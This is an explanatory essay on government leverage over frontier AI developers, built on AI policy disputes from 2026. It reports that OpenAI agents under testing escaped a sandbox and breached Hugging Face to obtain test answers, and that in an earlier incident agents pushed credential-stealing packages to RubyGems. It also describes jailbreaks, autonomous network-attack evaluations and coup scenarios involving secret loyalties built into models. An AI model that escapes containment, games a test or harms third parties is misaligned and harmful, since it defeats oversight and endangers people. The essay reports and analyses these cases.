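# Does government leverage over AI developers check private power or concentrate it further?

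## How confidential safety information becomes bargaining power

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They learn things about the safety of their models that they do not publish, and governments have begun to see some of this information, including test results, incident reports and, in some cases, the models themselves before release. Officials ask for it to protect the public, but it can also give them informational leverage, which is bargaining power that comes from knowing confidential facts about a company. An official who knows something damaging about a company and can also penalize it is in a strong position when the government wants something from it.

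People disagree about whether governments should have leverage over AI developers. Some argue that elected governments need it because AI companies are gaining abilities that only states once had. Others fear that it combines corporate and state power, or that it strengthens the executive branch at the expense of legislatures, courts and the public. Both groups have the same mechanism in mind, and one can describe it without taking a side.

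### What developers know that outsiders do not

Before a release, a developer tests whether its model can do things like break into a company network or help somebody make a pathogen. Many of the results stay inside the company. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Sharing the test scores would only partly close this gap. Benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk, according to the paper, and outsiders would still lack the developer's own interpretation of them.

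Developers also know where their safeguards fail. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to do what its guardrails should prevent. The developer's own testers are usually well placed to find jailbreaks and to tell whether a fix has worked.

Incidents are harder to hide, but their details can stay hidden for a long time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena 2026) pointed out that outsiders still could not say how hard the sandbox had been to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice,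 or whether there had been similar incidents before. In at least one earlier incident, in May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but did not report the RubyGems incident.

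The information gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups the missing facts into four categories: what these models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards it applies, and how it governs their use. Outsiders can at least test a model that is on sale, but they can't test an internal one. As a result, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator needs facts from the company about a model's training, capabilities and uses to show that the law covers the model, but often has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

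### How governments find out

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require large developers to report certain risks or incidents, though LawAI notes that a developer can limit what California learns by assessing its internal models less thoroughly.

Other information comes from voluntary testing. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examines models before release under agreements with the companies. The Next Web counted more than 40 evaluations since 2024. It noted that the centre cannot issue subpoenas or otherwise compel disclosure, so its leverage is "reputational and political". That leverage can be enough to influence releases. When more companies signed up in May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases but the reviews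 could still shape how and when new models reached the public.

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testimony, and a court can punish a company that ignores one. An agency can use it to get material that a company would never volunteer, but the agency still has to know roughly what to ask for, which is difficult when the model has never been used outside the company.

Officials need no legal power to receive a tip about a safety flaw. In June 2026 Amazon, which also builds AI models, told US officials about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Export controls followed, which led Anthropic to take its most powerful models offline. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already close to the rollout of one of those models because large banks planned to use it.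 A rival has the skill to find a real flaw and a commercial reason to exaggerate it, so the value of a tip depends on whether the official who receives it can verify the claim.

### From access to concession

A dispute over gun insurance in New York shows how a regulator's access can lead to a concession, at least by the account of the plaintiff, the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights organisation. Maria Vullo ran the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In 2017 a gun-control group tipped off prosecutors about legal defects in an insurance product that the NRA offered its members. The prosecutors passed the tip to Vullo's department, which investigated and found real violations.

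The NRA alleges that Vullo then met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in February 2018 and went through a range of technical infractions in the business, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). By the NRA's account, she told them that her department was "less interested in pursuing" the infractions unrelated to the NRA, so long as Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. The Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it happened, would violate the First Amendment. No court has found that it happened. An appeals court ruled in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from the suit, and the Supreme Court declined in February 2026 to take the case again. Vullo maintains that the allegations are false, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*.

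The alleged deal has the same five steps as a bargain over AI safety would have:

1. The government gains access to a company's affairs.
2. It learns something there that the public does not know.
3. It has discretion over a sanction, meaning any cost it can impose on the company, such as a fine, a delay, a lost contract, an export restriction or a damaging disclosure.
4. The company estimates what it stands to lose.
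5. The company concedes something, and the sanction does not come, or comes in a milder form.

Confidential safety information becomes bargaining power mainly because officials can keep it secret and choose whether to act on it. If the infractions at Lloyd's had been front-page news, Vullo could hardly have offered to overlook them, because legislators, customers and other prosecutors would have pressed for action. Outsiders are poorly placed to apply such pressure over AI because the US government publishes neither its framework for reviewing new models nor its evaluations of them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that the public therefore cannot scrutinise the benchmarks that companies do or do not meet.

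An official can bargain only over decisions that the law leaves to their discretion. A statute that fixed the consequence of each kind of jailbreak would leave little to bargain over. No such standard existed in June 2026. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that industry and government had no shared view of how severe a jailbreak must be to warrant concern. One of its sources thought that a common standard might have averted the export controls on Anthropic.

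Legal scholars disagree about this kind of informal pressure. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends it for rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and still shifting, but finds it much harder to justify in settled ones. Frontier AI clearly belongs to the first kind. Brito (2014), in a reply to Wu, notes that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid review, and Bambauer, in *Against Jawboning*, objects to threats that officials make at the edge of their authority or outside it. Wu's defence is weaker when applied to confidential safety information, because the uncertainty used to justify the threat also prevents outsiders from judging whether the demand was reasonable.

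### When a company gives way

The usual way of reasoning about sanctions goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974) that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could get by doing something else, so the chance of punishment matters as well as its size. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the standard form in the dictionary entry *Law, Public Enforcement of*. If an offender faces a fine f with probability p, the expected fine is p × f, and a risk-neutral person offends only when the gain exceeds it.

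The same arithmetic fits a company that faces a demand. Let p be the chance, as the company perceives it, that the government will impose a sanction if the company refuses. Let L be the loss that the sanction would cause. Refusal then has an expected cost of p × L, and the company accepts the demand when

cost of the concession < p × L.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, the government could delay the release of a developer's new model, which would cost the developer $950 million. At first officials know of nothing wrong with the model. A delay without grounds would look arbitrary and a court might overturn it, so the developer puts the chance of a delay at 5%. It will accept any demand that costs less than 0.05 × $950 million, or $47.5 million. Then officials learn of a jailbreak that the developer has failed to fix. A delay would still cost $950 million, but the developer now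 puts the chance at 40%. Without officials having to make a threat, the largest concession it would accept rises to 0.40 × $950 million, or $380 million.

This calculation gives the same result for any demand that costs the developer the same amount. A developer that would agree to a $300 million repair of the jailbreak would also agree to drop a lawsuit against the government, or to stop doing business with the president's critics, if officials asked for that instead and it also cost $300 million.

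The model is crude, and some of what it leaves out favours the official. Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on the perceived probability and size of a sanction, and that people may know neither very well, particularly when the size is discretionary. A developer knows its own secrets but may not know which of them the government has found, so a vague remark from a well-placed official could put as much pressure on it as actual evidence. A developer that could not survive the loss would also concede more than p × L to avoid the risk. Private bargains also tend to lead to more private bargains. Polinsky and Shavell observe that settlements hinder the growth of the law through precedent, and when a company concedes in private, the next company learns nothing about the limits of official power.

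Sanctions make companies careful only if careful companies are less likely to suffer them. Suppose that our hypothetical developer faces a 5% chance of the $950 million loss if it tests its models well and a 40% chance if it does not. Good testing is then worth 35% of $950 million, or $332.5 million. Now suppose that officials also start to threaten careful developers whenever they want a political favour, and that the careful developer's chance of the loss rises to 25%. Good testing is then worth only $142.5 million, so using leverage to get favours has weakened the developer's incentive to be safe. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that corrupt enforcers who extort money from the innocent weaken deterrence, because innocence then offers less protection.

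### Limiting a company and enlarging the executive

Whether such leverage checks power or concentrates it depends on how it affects several parties at once, and four terms help distinguish the possible outcomes. A check is a power that one actor can use to limit what another does with its own power. Executive aggrandizement occurs when an elected executive weakens, step by step, the institutions that limit its power. In corporate-state fusion, the executive and a few companies share control and protect each other's position, so neither limits the other. Capture occurs when a public body is steered by the companies it oversees or by their rivals. An accurate tip from a competitor is not capture, but a regulator that pursued only the flaws its favourite company reported would be close to it.

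One act can fit more than one of these descriptions. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts dealings between states and AI companies into four groups, according to which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. It classifies mandatory audits as state action that undermines corporate power, and compliance with regulation as corporate action that reinforces state power. A mandatory audit that a company complies with therefore fits both groups.

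The New York case has this double character too. The insurers admitted breaking the law, and their fines were an ordinary check on their conduct. If the NRA's account is true, the same investigation also gave an official power over political advocacy that no legislature had granted. The Supreme Court said explicitly that the illegality of the insurance did not shield Vullo from the First Amendment claim. Similarly, if the White House threatened to delay a release to make a developer fix a dangerous jailbreak, it would rightly limit the developer, but it would also gain a power over releases that no statute had defined. If the developer then received gentler treatment than its competitors in return for cooperating, the arrangement would begin to turn into fusion.

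### Six questions for every case

It is therefore not enough to ask whether a company gave in, or whether the public is safer for it. The same six questions apply to every case:

1. **Who held the information?** A testing institute that cannot punish anyone is in a different position from an office that reads the test results and also decides on the sanction.
2. **What law backed the sanction?** A penalty that a legislature defined in advance leaves an official less to trade than one that the official can improvise.
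3. **Did the demand concern safety?** Since p × L is the same either way, only the demand itself can answer this. The infractions at Lloyd's were a matter of insurance law, and the alleged demand was about guns.
4. **Who else saw the evidence?** Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, counts heads of state as well as company leaders among those who might try. It recommends that legislatures, and not only executives, build the technical capacity to oversee developers.
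5. **Could the company contest the decision?** A right to go to court is worth little if the harm is done before a judge can hear the case. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June 2026.
6. **Who held more power afterwards?** There may be several winners. A rival that supplied the tip can gain customers from the same order that gives the executive a new precedent.

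## The argument for government leverage and the argument against it

Early in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Several writers used the dispute to ask who should control such models. The arguments for giving the government the upper hand come from different people, but they fit together in four steps:

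1. AI companies are gaining abilities that used to belong to states.
2. Nobody elected the people who run these companies.
3. Competition and the companies' own rules do not restrain them enough.
4. An elected government must therefore be able to make them yield.

### Abilities that used to belong to states

The clearest evidence that companies are gaining such abilities comes from hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through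 without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These models also still fail against the hardest real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in trials on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

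The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could do with the released version. It is still the right result for judging the developer's power, because the developer can run its own model without safeguards.

Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the danger to scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports him as saying that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws in far greater numbers, though AI has not invented new ways to attack. Attacks on that scale used to require a large skilled staff, which mainly governments and some criminal groups could assemble. A developer can now get much of the same work from a model. The developer still cannot tax or imprison anyone, and the test results are no evidence that one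 has used its model this way, but they support a fairly strong claim about one ability that states prize.

However, companies may not keep that ability to themselves for long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an analysis by the AI Security Institute in which open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The institute cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability. If they do, a frontier developer's lead is valuable but brief, which weakens the comparison with a nuclear arsenal and limits what a government can achieve by pressuring a single company.

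### Unelected executives and the monopoly on force

Technology writer Ben Thompson made the best-known case about unelected power in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He asked what standard should govern the military's use of AI, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. He read Anthropic's position as leaving that decision to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is not accountable to the public.

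Thompson then took literally Amodei's January 2026 comparison between selling advanced AI chips to China and selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, Thompson argued, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He argued that the closer AI comes to that level of power, the more a company like Anthropic looks like a rival to the state. In his view, either Anthropic could accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

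Thompson distinguished his argument from a democratic one by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril. Luckey argued that citizens can vote out the officials who control the military but not a chief executive. Thompson agreed, but called his own argument more basic because it rested on what powerful states will tolerate. In an interview with the talk show TBPN, he said that the essay was "not a normative article" and that he wished he had included that caveat. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to those with power.

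Thompson takes a side in the essay, saying that he distrusts Amodei's judgement and would rather the US government held such power than Amodei. The blog Birchtree doubted his claim to give readers analysis without a political slant. Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, called the essay a case for fascism. Gruber (2026) quoted Patel but read the same passage as a case against rule by corporations.

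Read as a forecast, the essay gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, but it gives the public no reason to want the government to win, since a dictatorship would also crush a company that rivalled its army. Luckey's argument does give the public a reason, but only while voters can find out what officials are doing and remove them for it.

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, tried to give a more general reason in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because a government that a private militia could defeat can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. Americans may own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. If one company alone controlled an obedient superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, Smith argued that the company's chief executive would in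 effect rule the world. If several companies each had one, their leaders would be warlords to whom elected governments were subordinate. Smith is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes what he calls the Trump administration's pattern of persecution and lawlessness, yet he concluded that Anthropic had to submit.

Smith's argument depends on AI becoming powerful enough to defeat an army and staying obedient to its owners, and on governments lacking anything comparable. His examples also don't quite match his conclusion. The limits on tanks and bombs are general rules that apply to every citizen, so they are a good precedent for a law on dangerous AI but a weaker one for letting an official decide which company to punish. Smith also asks why no such law exists.

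### Why competition and company boards may not be enough

A government would need less leverage if something else already restrained the companies. Anthropic has one of the more elaborate systems of internal control. According to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They can give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, without losing that vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

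Public shareholders therefore have almost no control. The trust is a real check because it can replace most of the directors and its trustees have no shares to protect. But the public chooses neither the trustees nor the founders, and the trust's power can be amended. The filing supports the claim that internal governance does not make a developer answerable to outsiders. Only a crisis would show whether the trust would stop a reckless decision.

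Competition restrains AI companies in some ways and makes them less careful in others. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss both effects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Companies racing to build it may neglect safety to stay ahead. But they also have reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Amazon's tip about the jailbreak in Anthropic's model was an example of one company scrutinizing another's system. It had such a large effect only because officials could impose export controls.

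Governments can often discipline a supplier by being its biggest customer, but this hardly works with frontier AI developers. In the TBPN interview, Thompson explained that nuclear weapons began as a government programme, while AI costs so much that its developers have to sell to everyone. He put government contracts in the single-digit billions of dollars, against hundreds of billions a year in capital spending on AI. A developer can survive losing one such contract, so an official who wants it to yield needs a sanction that affects the rest of its business.

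### Countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith named the general idea "countervailing power" in *American Capitalism* (1952). Economists had relied on competition among sellers to keep each of them in check. Galbraith thought that this no longer worked in industries with a few giant firms, and that the restraint now came from the groups those firms bargained with. Large steel companies faced strong unions, and large manufacturers faced retail chains big enough to push prices down. Where the weaker side could not organise itself, he wanted the government to help, as it had helped American workers and farmers in the 1930s.

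Ordinary users cannot bargain with a frontier developer over how it tests its models, so on this view the state has to bargain for them. This stretches Galbraith's idea a little, because in his main examples the government strengthened other private groups, which then pursued their own interests. A government that uses confidential safety information as leverage keeps the new power for itself.

George Stigler, another economist, objected in 1954 that when two powerful parties face each other, they may simply divide the gains between them. A retail chain that gets a lower price from a manufacturer need not pass it on to shoppers. Likewise, an administration that wins a concession from an AI company may use it for its own ends, and the company may get something in return.

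### The power to ruin a company

One argument against government leverage concerns who would hold it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic officially arbitrarily and capriciously designated*, observed that people who defended the Pentagon by invoking the United States government in practice meant the executive branch. If a president gains power over AI companies that Congress never granted, this weakens Congress as well as the companies, and if it happens often enough, it amounts to executive aggrandizement.

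Dean Ball made the fullest version of this argument in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-wing think tank. Military contracts often contain technical limits, such as the conditions in which a jet is certified to fly. Ball concedes that Anthropic's terms felt more like limits on policy, which he thinks the military should probably not accept. But in his view the Pentagon could have used the ordinary remedy of cancelling the contract and adopting a purchasing rule that kept such terms out of classified work, including when they came in through a subcontractor.

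Ball objects to the punishment. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a measure he describes as being for firms controlled by foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Ball called this an attempt at "corporate murder", although he thought Hegseth almost surely lacked the power to carry it out.

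On property, he argues that a company must be able to refuse a sale. He imagines the military asking Google for the search data of individuals around the world and threatening it with the same label if it declined. Google would still formally own the data, but it could neither set terms nor refuse. On speech, he argues that a company expresses its views partly through how it decides to deploy its technology, so penalizing the decision also penalizes the view. The threat extends to customers, since any software they rely on could be labeled next.

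In the bargaining model from the previous section, a larger sanction lets officials demand more. A power to ruin a company raises L, the loss from the sanction, to the company's entire value. A hypothetical developer worth $600 billion that puts the chance of ruin at only 1% would accept any demand that cost less than 0.01 × $600 billion, or $6 billion. It would probably accept costlier demands too, because it could not survive the loss. Officials with this power need little evidence of a safety flaw, since a minor flaw, or a rumour of one, could serve as a pretext.

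Ball traces the problem to Congress. He argues that people who want a policy soon no longer expect a law, so they look for another legal tool that might work. A president, who can count on only one term, has a strong incentive to pursue each goal through existing powers. Ball therefore warns against equating democratic control with government control. Even Thompson thought the supply chain designation was probably too broad. Ball's evidence is a contract dispute, not a case of confidential safety information, but the incentive he describes would be stronger with safety information because an official could cite a secret test result that outsiders couldn't check.

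### When companies gain from the partnership

The other argument against leverage is about the fusion of government and corporate power. A company that an administration threatens can at least sue or complain in public, but one that benefits from the administration's power has no reason to do either.

Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight* explains the push to discipline Anthropic partly by a tension in the administration's aims. The administration wants top-down authority, but it relies on AI companies to carry out the changes it plans for the public sector. It therefore needs companies it can count on, and those companies can ask it for favours.

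Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes what the favours might be. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use "chokepoint" for a point in an economic or information network that others have to pass through, so its owner can shut them out. In a "Chokepoint State", according to the essay, the executive organises its work around such points so that it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The essay applies the idea to the June 2026 executive order, under which developers voluntarily show powerful new models to the government and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get them before the public.

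Because the order is voluntary, companies will take part only if they expect to gain. Leading developers have invested billions of dollars in AI and want protection from anything that would weaken their position. A partnership with the White House would give them the state's legitimacy and a say in who gets new technology. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and developers are the only outside group it names as helping to design the framework. Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the relevant agencies early and position themselves to be chosen. Smaller companies with fewer contacts in Washington would struggle to compete.

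The weakest part of the essay is its claim that large companies may gain more from shaping executive discretion than from comprehensive regulation. It also cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. It argues that a mandatory process would entrench the same companies even further. That may be so, but the essay's theory is hard to refute if it fits both support for a voluntary scheme and lobbying for a mandatory one.

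The worry does not depend on the theory, though. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. The same arrangement could therefore lead to fusion under one president and be used against developers under the next.

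### Fewer projects and fewer centres of power

In a paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson explain why the number of developers matters for both dangers. They compare a future in which several Western companies build AGI with one in which a single project does. The single project would have more resources than any one of those companies. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, so everyone else would be weaker by comparison.

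They expect frontier projects to work closely with the US government however many there are, but the government has limited attention to give them, and there is only one president. They argue that with fewer projects, each would get more of that attention, become more closely integrated with the state and gain access to its other resources. The project and the government would become less independent of each other. Something closer to a single centre of power would replace several companies and a government that could check one another.

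A single project could have safeguards, such as a rule that lets many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson consider these less robust than competition, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals. Their best guess is that centralisation would be bad on balance, but they are very uncertain. A single project would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but it is unclear how it would affect the race with China or the theft of models.

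Government leverage over several AI companies can concentrate power even without merging them, if officials use it to keep some developers out of the market or to give a few favourites early access. Officials could also use the same power over releases to check a dominant developer, by making it open its systems to outside testers.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that neither governments nor AI companies can safely be trusted with sole control. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. Replacing them with AI systems would remove that obstacle. A head of state could insist on military robots that put presidential orders first, even when the orders are illegal. A company's chief executive could have AI workers build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which the army might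 later use. Either could also cite security to claim exclusive use of the strongest systems. These scenarios involve AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025. They are useful because they show that the same technical access is dangerous in both a company and a government.

The report advises developers to write rules against helping with a coup into their terms of service for government contracts, which bears on the debate about Anthropic. Luckey considers a private limit on what elected leaders may do with military technology an affront to democracy, but in a coup it might be one of the few limits still in force. Ball applauds AI companies for caring about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, although he doubts that a defence contract is the right place to settle such questions. If countervailing power is worth having, the government needs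 some ability to restrain companies, and companies need some ability to refuse the government.

### Does an election justify discretion without a statute?

Thompson's appeal to democracy assumes that elected officials are applying laws. He names Congress alongside the president throughout, and his remedy for AI surveillance is new legislation and stronger oversight. But when Congress has passed no law on a subject, companies that defer to elected government are in practice deferring to the president's appointees. Gruber, who sympathised with the case against corporate rule, noted that Congress was absent from the affair.

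American law has long required more than an election victory to authorise executive action. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Tech Policy Press' *Expressive governance is a First Amendment threat hiding in plain sight* proposes a stricter rule, under which courts would require Congress to have clearly authorised any use of a discretionary executive power that burdens speech before it happens.

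The best reply is that a government that had to wait for a statute on each new danger would often act too late, because Congress seldom legislates as fast as AI advances. Only eight months passed between the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a weakly defended company and the announcement that two models had beaten its hardest network. Martin reported that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months.

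Urgency is a good argument for broad emergency powers, but Congress can grant those in advance and limit them. It could, for example, let an agency briefly delay a dangerous release and require it to justify the delay to a court. Urgency isn't a reason to leave an official free to choose both the penalty and the demand.

Secrecy weakens the democratic argument further, because elections hold officials to account only for what voters can learn about, at least eventually. When an official settles a safety problem in private, someone else with access to the evidence, such as a court or a committee of Congress, has to judge the decision on voters' behalf.

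### Does the case against leave private power unchecked?

The critics' argument also has a gap. *Trump, Anthropic, and What We Should Fear from AI*, a Chronicles article about an interview with Ball, complained that hardly anyone in the debate had defended letting private companies build AI with such capabilities at all. Ball's essay is open to the same complaint. Cancelling a contract and changing purchasing rules would protect the military from a supplier it distrusts, but neither would help against a developer that trained a model able to break into well-defended networks and never tried to sell it to the government.

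Ball objects to arbitrary punishment, a position compatible with general rules. In The Frontier's *Anthropic, State, and Utopia with Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan*, Ball and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, discussed arrangements between nationalisation and anarchy, as well as the inevitability of regulation. The Chokepoint State essay likewise takes some form of regulation as given, rather than calling for a free market, and examines how each form distributes public and private power.

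Thompson and Ball agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Both think legislation should settle what AI may be used for, and neither is confident that Congress will pass it. They disagree about whether the executive or the company should prevail in the meantime. Thompson thinks a company that holds out against the executive invites its own destruction and claims a power that no voter gave it. Ball thinks that if the executive can destroy a company for holding out, the company's legal rights will mean little by the time Congress passes a law.

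Other writers disagree about which legislature should fill the gap. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress must act now and that the states should not control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, the states have an opening to protect their citizens, and perhaps a moral duty to do so. State laws would at least make developers answer to more than one government, and a president could not waive them as a favour. But state officials could still be tempted to trade enforcement for political favours, which the NRA accused a New York state official of doing.

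## Anthropic's two disputes with the US administration in 2026

The Trump administration imposed two different sanctions on Anthropic in 2026. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department used export law to cut foreigners off from the company's two strongest models, after Amazon confidentially reported a way past their safeguards. Officials needed no secret information about Anthropic's models to impose the first sanction, so comparing the two helps separate the power a government gains from safety information from the power the sanction provides by itself.

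### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good relationship between them and Anthropic. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude.

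In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's affiliates, or any other agency. He also raised the almost opposite possibility that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

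The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

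Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### A sanction that needed no secret

The Pentagon got its leverage from the size of the sanction and did not use confidential safety information. Anthropic's limits were in its terms of use, and Amodei had defended them in an essay and a newspaper interview.

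If the Pentagon had only cancelled its agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million. The company told the court that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about what an association with the company might mean for them. In the p × L model, Hegseth raised the loss (L) by reaching beyond the military to Anthropic's other customers, and he raised the chance of the sanction (p) by setting a deadline.

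Anthropic refused anyway. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it, so conceding would have been a major sacrifice. It may also have expected a judge to reduce the loss. It sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin ordered the government to suspend the measures while the case continued. Access to a court lowers L, so a company that can expect a quick hearing can resist more.

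The Pentagon's technical case was also wrong on a central point. It rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government stopped pressing the claim in court. Lin concluded that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the Pentagon had let it respond beforehand. Officials who can impose a severe enough sanction can therefore exert pressure without informational leverage, even when they are mistaken.

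### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, and a difference in their wording decided the litigation. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress wrote it because it feared attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Congress assigned challenges under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts.

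Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. The statute did not authorise Hegseth to exclude a company from other agencies or to forbid all defence contractors to deal with it.

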